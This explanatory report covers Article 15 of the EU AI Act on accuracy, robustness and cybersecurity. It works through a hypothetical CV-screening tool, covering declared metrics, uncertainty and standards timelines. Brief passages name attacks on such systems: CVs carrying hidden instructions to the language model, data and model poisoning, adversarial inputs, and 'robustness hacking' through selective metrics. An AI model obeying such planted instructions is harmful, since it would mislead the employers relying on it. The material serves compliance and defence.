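# Threat Models and Benchmark Refresh for Accuracy and Robustness Claims under Article 15 of the EU AI Act

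## What Article 15 requires and when it applies

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and grades its rules by the harm an AI system could do. It bans a few practices, and for most systems it requires nothing or only labels and notices. High-risk AI systems fall in between, and their makers must meet a series of technical requirements before selling them. Article 15, the last in that series, requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout its lifecycle.

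These requirements do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the start to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for the rest. One of the main reasons was that the technical standards were late. The standards for accuracy and robustness are still at an early stage, so a company preparing today has little more than the text of the law to work from.

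### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) names recruitment, creditworthiness assessment, education, biometrics and law enforcement among them. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. A system is high-risk on this second ground if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

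The Omnibus, published in the Official Journal as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed the product group. A component that serves only convenience or efficiency does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. AI systems in Section B products can still be high-risk, but Article 15 does not apply to them directly. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

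Article 15 is mainly the provider's responsibility. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked, defines the provider as the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. An employer that builds a system for its own hiring is both a provider and a deployer.

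A hypothetical software company sells employers a tool built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to process and produce language. An employer enters a vacancy and the applications for it, and the tool ranks the applications by fit. The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The software company is the provider, and each employer is a deployer. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people. Ranking applicants by their personal data is profiling, so the tool is not exempt.

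The software company may well have bought access to a language model that another firm trained, but it remains responsible for the whole tool. The Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier commits to giving the provider the information, technical access and other help needed to comply. Since the Omnibus, a breach of that rule can lead to a fine.

### Training data, test set and distribution

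The company needs training data to adapt the language model to its task. Suppose it has 100,000 applications to past vacancies, and experienced recruiters have marked each one as meeting the vacancy's requirements or not. It uses 90,000 of them for training. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numerical values, until the outputs match the recruiters' marks as closely as possible.

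A model can score well on those 90,000 applications partly by memorising their peculiarities. The company therefore keeps the other 10,000, called the held-out test set, out of training and tries the finished tool on them. If the tool agrees with the recruiters on 9,000 of the 10,000, its estimated accuracy is 90%.

That figure holds for sets of applications with a similar distribution to the test set. A distribution is the relative frequency of different inputs and correct answers in a given setting. Here it includes the share of applications for nursing and for warehouse work, the languages and lengths of the CVs, and the proportion of applicants who meet the requirements. If the company split its 100,000 applications at random, the training data and the test set have practically the same distribution. A hospital that receives only nursing applications has a different one, so the 90% may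 not hold there.

The Act defines two of these terms in its own way. "Training data" are data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. "Testing data" are data used for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service. Because the second definition covers only evaluation before that point, evidence about later performance has to come from other sources, chiefly the post-market monitoring that the Act requires of providers.

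### The five paragraphs of Article 15

The wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page is still the original, because the Omnibus left the article alone.

The provider's central duty, set out in paragraph 1, is to design and develop the system so that it achieves "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and performs consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle. The Act gives no minimum figure and does not define "appropriate" or "consistently".

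Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies", working with stakeholders such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. A benchmark is a shared test with a common scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. The paragraph creates no benchmark and does not oblige any provider to use one. For now, the software company chooses its own test set and metric, within the limits of the Act's other provisions.

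Under paragraph 3, the provider must state the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics (the declared accuracy) in the instructions for use. Article 15 itself requires a declaration only for accuracy, but Article 13 extends the duty to robustness and cybersecurity.

Paragraph 4 covers robustness to problems not caused by an attacker. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or in its environment, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. For the recruitment tool, these could include a badly scanned CV or an employer's database that swaps two fields. Permitted solutions include backup systems and fail-safe plans.

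The same paragraph requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls "feedback loops". Suppose the recruitment tool updated itself on employers' decisions about whom to interview. Applicants it ranked low would rarely get an interview, so the tool would rarely receive data showing that it had ranked them wrongly, and its errors would feed into its next round of training.

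Under paragraph 5 the system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. An applicant who hides instructions to the language model in a CV is making such an attempt. The solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. They must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack that are specific to AI:

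- manipulation of the training data (data poisoning)
- manipulation of pre-trained components, such as a bought-in language model (model poisoning)
- inputs that an attacker designs to make the model err (adversarial examples or model evasion)
- confidentiality attacks
- model flaws, which the text places in the same list although a flaw is a weakness and no attack in itself

The words "where appropriate" let the provider argue that an item on the list is irrelevant to its system. The Commission's summary, printed above the article, omits them from its version of the list, but the summary has no legal force.

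### The duties around it

Article 15 would be hard to enforce on its own, since it has no figures and no procedure. Other articles supply the procedure.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's lifecycle and to test the AI system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set beforehand. Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider to write technical documentation before sale and keep it current. The documentation must include the metrics, the main characteristics of the test data, signed and dated test reports, and the cybersecurity measures. Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect, and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Article 43 requires the provider to show, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets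 the requirements before it goes on the market. Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provider's obligations.

The provider of the recruitment tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body checks the 90% figure before the first employer relies on it. Whether the figure was honest and well founded may come up only when an authority later asks for the documentation, so the quality of that documentation matters a good deal. The authority is normally a national one, but it is the Commission's AI Office if the same company or corporate group develops both the language model and the recruitment tool.

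For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies that are larger than SMEs but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet total of at most €129 million. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €3 million for such a breach, down from €15 million before the Omnibus.

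The Omnibus did not change Articles 9 and 13, Annexes III and IV, or the definition of a substantial modification, the kind of later change that requires a new conformity assessment. Article 11 now lets SMEs and small mid-caps supply the Annex IV documentation in a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. A more consequential amendment, for regulated products, is a new paragraph in Article 2 that allows the Commission to limit the application of specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where sectoral product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the details by 2 August 2027. Parts of Article 15 may therefore not apply to some medical devices or toys, although the overall level of protection must not fall. This power does not cover the recruitment tool, which falls under Annex III.

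### Application dates

The Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements apply to Annex III systems, which include the recruitment tool, from 2 December 2027, and to systems in products regulated under Section A of Annex I from 2 August 2028. Cooley calculates that this defers the requirements by 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second. Legal 500 points out that the dates are fixed and do not depend on when standards are published, and it advises companies not to count on a further extension.

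Article 111 sets a separate rule for systems already on the market. If the provider placed a high-risk system on the market or put it into service before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly from that date on. According to the recitals, this rule works by type and model, so once one unit has lawfully gone on the market, the provider can keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same.

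If the software company sells its first licence in October 2027, it could sell the identical tool to new employers in 2029 without meeting Article 15. It would probably lose that exemption if it replaced the underlying language model with a newer one in the meantime. Orrick's summary uses the phrase "substantially modified" for the test, while Article 111 refers to significant changes in design, but recital 177 of the original Act treats the two notions as equivalent in substance. It is still unclear how a rule about "units" applies to software that a company hosts centrally and updates every few weeks, though such products seem unlikely to stay exempt for long.

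As a partial exception, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. This deadline appears in the Act's paragraph on systems already on the market, so the safer reading is that a new system sold to a city council in 2028 must comply from the start. Cooley, however, presents 2030 as an extended deadline for all public-sector systems.

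### Standards and guidelines

A harmonised standard usually supplies the detail that a requirement as open as Article 15 leaves out. The Commission requests the standard, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write it through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it then reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. A provider who follows the standard gains a presumption of compliance with the requirements it covers only once that reference is published. Use of the standard is voluntary, but a provider who shows compliance by other means has to make the whole case itself.

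So far one standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it is the first harmonised standard under the AI Act and gives a presumption of compliance with Article 17, on quality management. The Commission announced the listing on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, already listed the standard among JTC 21's published work in July, so it existed for at least about three months before it had this legal effect. A quality management standard covers how a provider organises its work, but not how accurate a recruitment tool should be or how to measure that accuracy.

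The standards closest to Article 15 are further behind. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, published the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, on 15 May and took comments until 15 July. The new accuracy and robustness standards have no public drafts yet. JTC 21 had planned to cover both in one part of its "AI trustworthiness framework", but has since given each its own project. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entries give 4 August 2026 as the start date for both Part 4, Accuracy, and Part 5, Robustness.

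| Subject | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Reference in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | In development, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Draft; German comment period ended 15 July 2026 |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | prEN 18229-4 | Project since 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18229-5 | Project since 4 August 2026 |

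Between August 2026 and 2 December 2027, just under 16 months, the committee would have to draft the accuracy standard, consult on it, vote and publish it, and the Commission would have to complete its review. It would be unwise to plan on having a listed standard by then. Without one, the recruitment tool's provider would face more work and less certainty, but would still do its own assessment. Makers of some regulated products could lose the option to skip an outside assessor. Product law gives them that option if they follow harmonised standards, but the amended Article 43 allows it only if harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If neither covers accuracy, these manufacturers would need an outside assessor.

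International standards can help in the meantime, but following them does not by itself create a presumption of conformity. Portail Qualité lists ISO/IEC 24029, a published series on the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 23282, a project on evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems. ISO/IEC 23282 would suit the recruitment tool better.

In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained about the drafting of these standards to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It objected that the Commission had not required CEN and CENELEC to disclose the members of JTC 21 and the interests they represent, that the minutes were not public, and that big technology companies dominated the work. The inquiry closed on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency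 and accountability*, 2026). Two days later Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho nevertheless asked the Commission to ensure greater transparency in how the standards organisations develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An April letter from Anjinho (2026) had raised the harder question of whether the Commission has any legal means of requiring this of them. Providers and critics outside the committee cannot easily find out why a draft sets a given test, and DIN charges from €149.80 for the cybersecurity draft alone.

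Commission guidelines could fill part of the gap. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 but sets no deadline for them. They were evidently still missing in July 2026, when the Omnibus recitals gave the late arrival of standards and "alternative guidance" as a reason for the delay. A provider should check the European Commission's *AI Act* page for anything newer. Related guidelines on how the Act fits together with product law are due by 1 August 2027, and guidance with a template for the post-market monitoring plan is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the recruitment tool has to comply.

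### Two other routes for cybersecurity

For the cybersecurity part of Article 15, and only for that part, Article 42 offers two alternatives to a harmonised standard.

The Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, lets the EU set up certification schemes for digital products and services. A high-risk system with a certificate or statement of conformity from such a scheme is presumed to comply with Article 15 if the Official Journal has published a reference to the scheme. The presumption extends only to the Article 15 requirements that the certificate or statement covers. For example, a certificate for a recruitment tool's access controls would not establish whether an attacker could poison its training data.

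The other route is through the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements, meaning most hardware and software on the EU market. That law already had a rule on high-risk AI systems, and the Omnibus added a reference to it in Article 42 to make it easier to find. Under that rule, a system counts as compliant with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The provider of the recruitment tool would therefore still have to deal with poisoned data and manipulated CVs. It would also have to check whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers its product, since a service that employers reach only through a web browser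 may fall outside it.

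## What a claim of accuracy or robustness states

Suppose the software company retrains its recruitment tool and tests it on 2,000 new applications. The tool ranks 1,840 correctly, so the company prints "92% accurate" in the instructions for use. The figure is true, but an employer cannot work out from it how many good applicants the tool will miss, or whether the result would hold for the jobs the employer wants to fill. The employer also needs to know the metric, the population, the period, the decision threshold, the system version and the uncertainty.

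### Metric and decision threshold

The tool gives every application a score from 0 to 100 and lists the highest scores first. To count right and wrong answers, the company also needs a decision threshold, a score above which the tool treats an applicant as qualified. Suppose that recruiters consider 200 of the 2,000 applicants qualified. Two quite different thresholds could then produce the same 1,840 correct answers:

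| | Threshold 70 | Threshold 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants above the threshold (of 200) | 100 | 180 |
| Unqualified applicants above the threshold (of 1,800) | 60 | 140 |
| Accuracy: share of all answers that are correct | 92% | 92% |
| Recall: share of qualified applicants above the threshold | 50% | 90% |
| Precision: share of those above the threshold who are qualified | 62.5% | 56% |

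With the threshold at 70, the tool misses half of the qualified applicants. At 50 it misses one in ten, but recruiters must read 320 applications instead of 160. A program that rejected everyone would score 90% on the same test, only two points below the tool's 92%.

The Act does not define accuracy. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) infer from the phrase "relevant accuracy metrics" that accuracy is a goal which different metrics can measure, and that the provider chooses the metric. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) equates accuracy in the Act with performance, meaning the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. It also treats the share of correct answers as only one possible measure.

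In its ninth compliance guide, which is non-binding, Spain's AI supervisor asks providers to show that a metric fits the system's intended purpose and helps to reduce the risks identified in their risk analysis (AESIA, 2025). For the recruitment tool, one obvious risk is that qualified people never reach a recruiter. Recall measures this directly, while accuracy can stay at 92% even as recall falls from 90% to 50%.

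In one of AESIA's two worked examples, a system separates true reports from false ones, and the main risk is treating a true report as false. The provider chooses the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen true report scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. This metric does not depend on a threshold, so it cannot show how many true reports the system rejects at the threshold in use. The provider also reports a confusion matrix, which does show this because it counts each kind of right and wrong answer. In an annex to the Spanish original that lists metrics by type of model, AESIA recommends the precision-recall curve over the ROC curve when the classes are unbalanced, such as when only one applicant in ten is qualified.

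The other example, an employee promotion system, is closer to the recruitment tool. Its provider chooses discounted cumulative gain, which rewards a ranking for placing the best candidates near the top. In a common version, a suitable candidate in first place earns 1 point, in third place 0.5 and in seventh place 0.33. This makes sense if managers read only the top of the list. A provider could scale such a score to a percentage and declare "92%", but that would not mean the system gave 1,840 correct answers out of 2,000.

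AESIA also wants providers to record why they chose a metric and to compare the system with simpler baseline models. A trivial baseline, such as the program that rejects everyone, helps readers interpret the metric but should not be the only comparison. Some of the guide's advice may change because it refers to a combined draft standard on accuracy and robustness, which the standards committee has since split in two.

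### Population, groups and uncertainty

The 2,000 applications are a sample, and another 2,000 from the same source would have given a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the company repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true accuracy. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, the usual approximation is:

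*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.92 and *n* = 2,000, the margin is 1.2 percentage points and the interval runs from about 90.8% to 93.2%.

Smaller groups give much wider intervals. Suppose 100 of the applicants are over 55 and the tool ranks 85 of them correctly. The interval around 85% runs from about 78% to 92%, so the tool might be almost as accurate for these applicants as for everyone else, or much less accurate. To cut the margin to 2 points, the company would need about 1,225 applications from people over 55.

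The difference may be real even though the two intervals meet at the edges. The tool is right about 1,755 of the other 1,900 applicants, or 92.4%. The gap between the groups is therefore 7.4 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 14.5 points. This is some evidence of a real gap, but a weak basis for estimating its size. The evidence would be weaker if the company had compared twenty groups and picked out this one, because chance alone would produce about one such result in twenty comparisons. AESIA's list of statistical tests includes the Bonferroni correction, which addresses this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

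The formula also assumes that the applications are independent. If they came from 40 vacancies with 50 applicants each, errors would probably cluster, because one badly worded vacancy can cause errors for many applicants. A correlation of only 0.05 between errors within a vacancy would widen the margin from 1.2 to 2.2 points. Neither margin accounts for mistakes by the recruiters who marked the test set, or for an employer whose applicants differ from the sample.

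### Where the Act requires each part

Most of the claim appears in two documents. Employers receive the instructions for use, whose contents are listed on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. Authorities can ask for the technical documentation, which follows the list on the Commission's *Annex IV* page.

| Part of the claim | Example | Instructions for use: Article 13(3)(b) | Technical documentation: Annex IV |
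|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Share of correct answers | Point (ii) | Points 2(g) and 4, including why the metric is appropriate |
| Population | Applications to 60 employers; applicants over 55 | Points (v) and (vi), "when appropriate" | Points 2(g) and 3, including accuracy for specific groups |
| Period | January to June 2027 | Not explicit; point (vi) could cover it | Not explicit; point 2(g) requires the main characteristics of the test data and dated reports |
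| Decision threshold | 50 out of 100 | Not explicit; point (vii) covers information for interpreting the output | Not explicit; point 2(b) covers the main classification choices |
| System version | 3.2 | Not explicit | Points 1(a), 1(c) and 6 |
| Uncertainty | 90.8% to 93.2% | Not explicit | Not explicit |

Article 13 requires results for specific groups only "when appropriate". Point 3 of Annex IV has no such qualifier, although the whole annex applies only as far as it is relevant to the system. The company might therefore have to record the 85% in its own file but could still argue that employers need not see it. That argument would be hard to defend for a recruitment tool, because an employer who knew about the gap could check older people's applications by hand.

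The date on a test report is a poor substitute for the period its data cover. A report signed in November 2027 may be based on job applications from 2022, and the job market will have changed since then.

The most surprising omission is an explicit rule on uncertainty. The closest text is in a recital, which explains the law but is not binding. This recital, on the European Commission's *Recital 74* page, urges providers to describe performance without "misunderstandings or misleading statements". A figure of 85% from 100 applications could well mislead if it is reported without its uncertainty. AESIA goes further and recommends a "model card", a short factual description of the model that explains the decision thresholds, gives measures of uncertainty such as confidence intervals, and states how the provider calculated each value.

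A complete declaration can be short. The company could write that version 3.2, with the threshold at 50, agreed with experienced recruiters on 92% of 2,000 applications (95% interval 90.8% to 93.2%), and that the applications were drawn at random from those that 60 employers received between January and June 2027. It could add recall, precision, and the 85% figure for applicants over 55 with its interval.

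### Average error and worst-case error

Even the complete declaration covers only ordinary applications from one source. A claim of robustness is about how the system performs when its inputs change, and it matters a lot whether the change is accidental or someone made it to cause an error.

Let *f*(*x*) be the tool's answer for application *x*, and *y* the correct answer. Let *L* be 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. *P*(*x*, *y*) is the relative frequency of each pair in the distribution from which the company drew its test set, and *Q*(*x*, *y*) is its relative frequency in another distribution, such as next year's applications. *A*(*x*) is the set of versions of *x* that an attacker could submit.

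- Expected error on one distribution: *E*(*P*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) · *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)
- Error on a shifted distribution: *E*(*Q*) = Σ *Q*(*x*, *y*) · *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)
- Worst-case error: *W*(*P*) = Σ *P*(*x*, *y*) · max *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*), where the maximum is over every *x′* in *A*(*x*)

The test estimates *E*(*P*) at 8%. If the company knows how large a shift is, it can put an upper limit on *E*(*Q*). Suppose one in ten of next year's applications comes from an occupation new to the tool, and the rest are like the old ones. Even if the tool gets all of those applications from the new occupation wrong, its error rises only to 0.9 × 8% + 10% = 17.2%.

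*E*(*P*) gives no such limit for worst-case error. Suppose an applicant can word each CV in 1,000 ways, and for every CV the tool fails on one of them. Its average error over all wordings is 0.1%, but its worst-case error is 100%, because an attacker needs only the one wording that works. A maximum is never smaller than the average of the same values, so the average gives only a lower limit on the maximum. The test set may also contain none of the attacker's inputs. If none of the 2,000 applications contains hidden instructions to the language model, the 92% does not measure how the tool handles CVs that do.

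Computer vision research shows how large the difference can be. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained models to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and measured their accuracy as the attacker's power grew. The limit is the largest change to any pixel value, in steps of 1/255 of the full range. One model had these results:

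| Largest permitted change per pixel value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92.08% |
| 1/255 | 86.44% |
| 2/255 | 80.44% |
| 4/255 | 66.69% |
| 8/255 | 43.45% |

"92% accurate" and "43% accurate" both correctly describe this model. A provider making a claim about attacks therefore has to state which changes the attacker may make, in addition to everything in an ordinary accuracy claim. CVs have no natural equivalent of a limit on pixel changes, so the provider has to define the permitted changes itself.

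A robustness claim must also state how the tester searched for the worst case. Better attacks may reveal more failures than the tester found, so the measured error is only a lower limit on the worst-case error. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts such testing with robustness certificates, which prove that no permitted change to the input can alter the model's answer. Certificates are rigorous but often conservative, so they may fail to confirm robustness that the model has.

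### The legal split between robustness and cybersecurity

Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for performance both under a shifted distribution and under attack, but the Act separates the two. Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 of Article 15, on errors, faults and inconsistencies, as covering unintentional causes, and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones. On this reading, the Act uses "robustness" for what researchers call non-adversarial robustness and treats adversarial robustness as cybersecurity.

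In the formulas above, *E*(*Q*) corresponds mostly to paragraph 4 and *W*(*P*) to paragraph 5. The match is imperfect because an attacker who poisons the training data changes *f* rather than *x*, and one who extracts confidential data may not cause any wrong answers.

Nolte and colleagues trace the split to the Commission's first draft of the Act in 2021. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds had placed resilience to attack under "technical robustness", and recital 27 still does. Technical authors often keep the older usage. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), for example, groups drift, adversarial attacks and component failures under technical robustness. A provider who buys a "robustness test" should therefore check which of these the tester examined, because a report on badly scanned CVs would be no evidence of resilience to attack under paragraph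 5.

The boundary matters in practice because paragraph 4 requires technical and organisational measures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must also take organisational measures, such as staff procedures, against attacks. They also point to a conflict with the Cybersecurity Act, which defines cyber threats broadly enough to include accidents. A certificate under that law can support compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15, although "cybersecurity" has different meanings in the two laws.

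Another mismatch is that researchers mostly test models, while Article 15 applies to systems. The recruitment tool also has software that extracts text from the CVs. If the software extracts 97% of them properly, the model gives the right answer for 95% of those, and every badly extracted CV leads to a wrong answer, then the system's accuracy is 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%. A company that declared the model's 95% would overstate the accuracy employers get.

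Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider must assess each component individually and then aggregate the results. They rely largely on paragraph 5, which lists training data, pre-trained components and inputs separately. For declared accuracy, component tests are probably not enough. Article 13 requires providers to state the accuracy of the high-risk system, and the multiplication above works only because the 95% refers to exactly the CVs the software extracts properly. Testing the whole tool on original CV files avoids that assumption.

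### "Appropriate" and "as resilient as possible"

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as the specific form of the general principle in paragraph 1, so for robustness "appropriate" means "as resilient as possible". Paragraph 5 requires only that systems be "resilient" to attack, with solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act is slightly stricter about accidents than about attacks, perhaps because providers have more control over their own errors than over other people's behaviour.

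The phrase "shall be resilient" is unlikely to impose an absolute duty, although it has no qualification and could therefore be read as stronger than "as possible". No provider can foresee every attack, and the text refers to circumstances and risks. "As possible" is also limited, because Article 8 ties all the requirements to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and Article 9 allows some remaining risk and a balance between requirements. The company does not have to spend without limit on reading damaged scans, but it would find it hard to justify ignoring a cheap and well-known remedy.

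None of this sets a minimum level of accuracy. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) regards the open wording as consistent with a law that covers every kind of AI system, but concludes that the wording needs to be complemented by detailed standards. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 15 into questions for developers of tools like this one, such as which technical measures check the level of accuracy and what their limitations are. Developers may discover a missing test by answering these questions, but they can't determine from the answers whether 92% is enough. The company has to argue that from the tool's purpose, the harm its errors cause and what comparable tools achieve.

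### What "consistently" could mean

Paragraph 1 also does not define "consistently". Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance over time could count as consistency. Variance is the average squared distance of a series of values from their mean, so it is small when a tool's accuracy hardly changes from month to month.

The trouble is that a bad tool can pass this test easily. Consider three tools over six months:

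| Tool | Monthly accuracy (%) | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently poor | 60, 61, 59, 60, 61, 59 | 60 | 0.7 |
| Improving | 88, 90, 92, 94, 96, 98 | 93 | 11.7 |
| Deteriorating | 98, 96, 94, 92, 90, 88 | 93 | 11.7 |

The poor tool has by far the lowest variance. The improving and deteriorating tools have the same variance because the measure doesn't depend on the order of the months, although only the deteriorating tool should worry an employer. The suggestion could still work as part of a larger test, since paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level as well as consistency, and the poor tool would presumably not reach that level. Nolte and colleagues leave open how much variance is acceptable because that depends on the context.

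A common measure of robustness, the difference between accuracy on ordinary and on altered inputs, has the same weakness. A tool whose accuracy falls from 60% to 59% looks more robust than one whose accuracy falls from 92% to 85%. The choice of metric can also make a tool look more robust than it is. In the example with two thresholds, accuracy stayed at 92% while recall differed by 40 points. If altered CVs had caused that drop in recall, a provider who reported only accuracy could have claimed perfect robustness. Nolte and colleagues call for research into such "robustness hacking".

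For consistency, AESIA's guide instead asks systems to meet minimum levels that the provider sets in advance. With a minimum of 90%, the poor tool fails at once, the deteriorating tool fails in the sixth month, and the improving tool fails only in its first. However, a tool could slide from 98% to 90% without breaching the minimum. The most sensible approach is probably to combine a minimum with a limit on how far accuracy may fall from the declared level. Both would have to allow for chance, because with 100 applications a month, even a tool with a constant true accuracy of 92% would often show results 3 points higher or lower.

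### Whether robustness costs accuracy

A provider seeking appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity may find that improving one worsens another. In machine learning, the dispute over this trade-off is mainly about accuracy and adversarial robustness, which the Act treats as a matter of cybersecurity.

Some researchers hold that a conflict between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes this view to Tsipras and colleagues, who showed it for certain distributions, and to Ilyas and colleagues, who explained it by features that predict the right answer but change when the input is altered slightly. *From Approximation to Emergence* states the result as an informal theorem.

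Suppose a classifier can use one strong clue, which is right 90% of the time, and 400 independent weak ones. Each weak clue is a number that varies around +0.1 when the correct answer is "yes" and around −0.1 when it is "no", with a standard deviation of 1. Alone, each weak clue is right only 54% of the time. The average of all 400 has a standard deviation of only 0.05 and is right 97.7% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every weak clue by 0.2 can swap the two means, which makes the average wrong 97.7% of the time. A classifier that has to withstand this attacker must ignore the weak clues and accept 90% accuracy.

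Others reply that real data need not look like this. Nolte and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues and Raghunathan and colleagues, both from 2020, for the view that a model can be both accurate and robust. If inputs with different correct answers always differ by more than twice the change an attacker is allowed to make, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier must exist, because no altered input could have come from two inputs with different correct answers. Any loss of accuracy would then come from the training method or a shortage of data. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* reports that additional unlabelled data can reduce the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

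These positions are compatible because one concerns what must happen on some distributions and the other concerns what is possible on others. In practice, training models to resist attacks still lowers their accuracy substantially, at least for images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared models trained this way with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the robust models classified 50% to 84% of unaltered images correctly, against 93.58% for the reference model, so even the best of them was nearly 10 percentage points less accurate. The gap remained substantial between models with the same architecture, and its size depended on the dataset.

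Training that improves accuracy on unaltered images does not always reduce accuracy under attack. When *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* put more weight on unaltered images in training, a smaller network improved both on those images (from 92.08% to 92.77%) and under the strongest attack (from 43.45% to 44.85%). A larger network improved on unaltered images but dropped from 48.27% to 46.63% under attack. The differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them. It is also uncertain how well any of these image results carry over to a language model that reads CVs.

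The Act lets the provider decide how to balance accuracy and robustness, but point 2(b) of Annex IV requires it to record its decisions about trade-offs. Suppose a company can sell a version of its CV-screening system that judges 92% of ordinary CVs and 50% of manipulated ones correctly, or another that judges 88% and 75% correctly. The first version makes fewer errors overall as long as fewer than about 14% of applicants manipulate their CVs. That calculation treats all errors as equal, but a dishonest applicant who gets through may take an interview from an honest one. The company would have to record how it weighed the two kinds of error and why it expected a given share of manipulated CVs.

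## The classes of attack that Article 15 names

An attacker can interfere with a machine-learning system through its training data, the model itself or its inputs, and can learn secrets from its outputs. Article 15(5) names an attack of each kind and adds "model flaws". Security engineers classify the damage by which of three properties it affects. A system has integrity if it gives the answers it should, availability if people can use it when they need it, and confidentiality if outsiders cannot obtain what its owner keeps secret.

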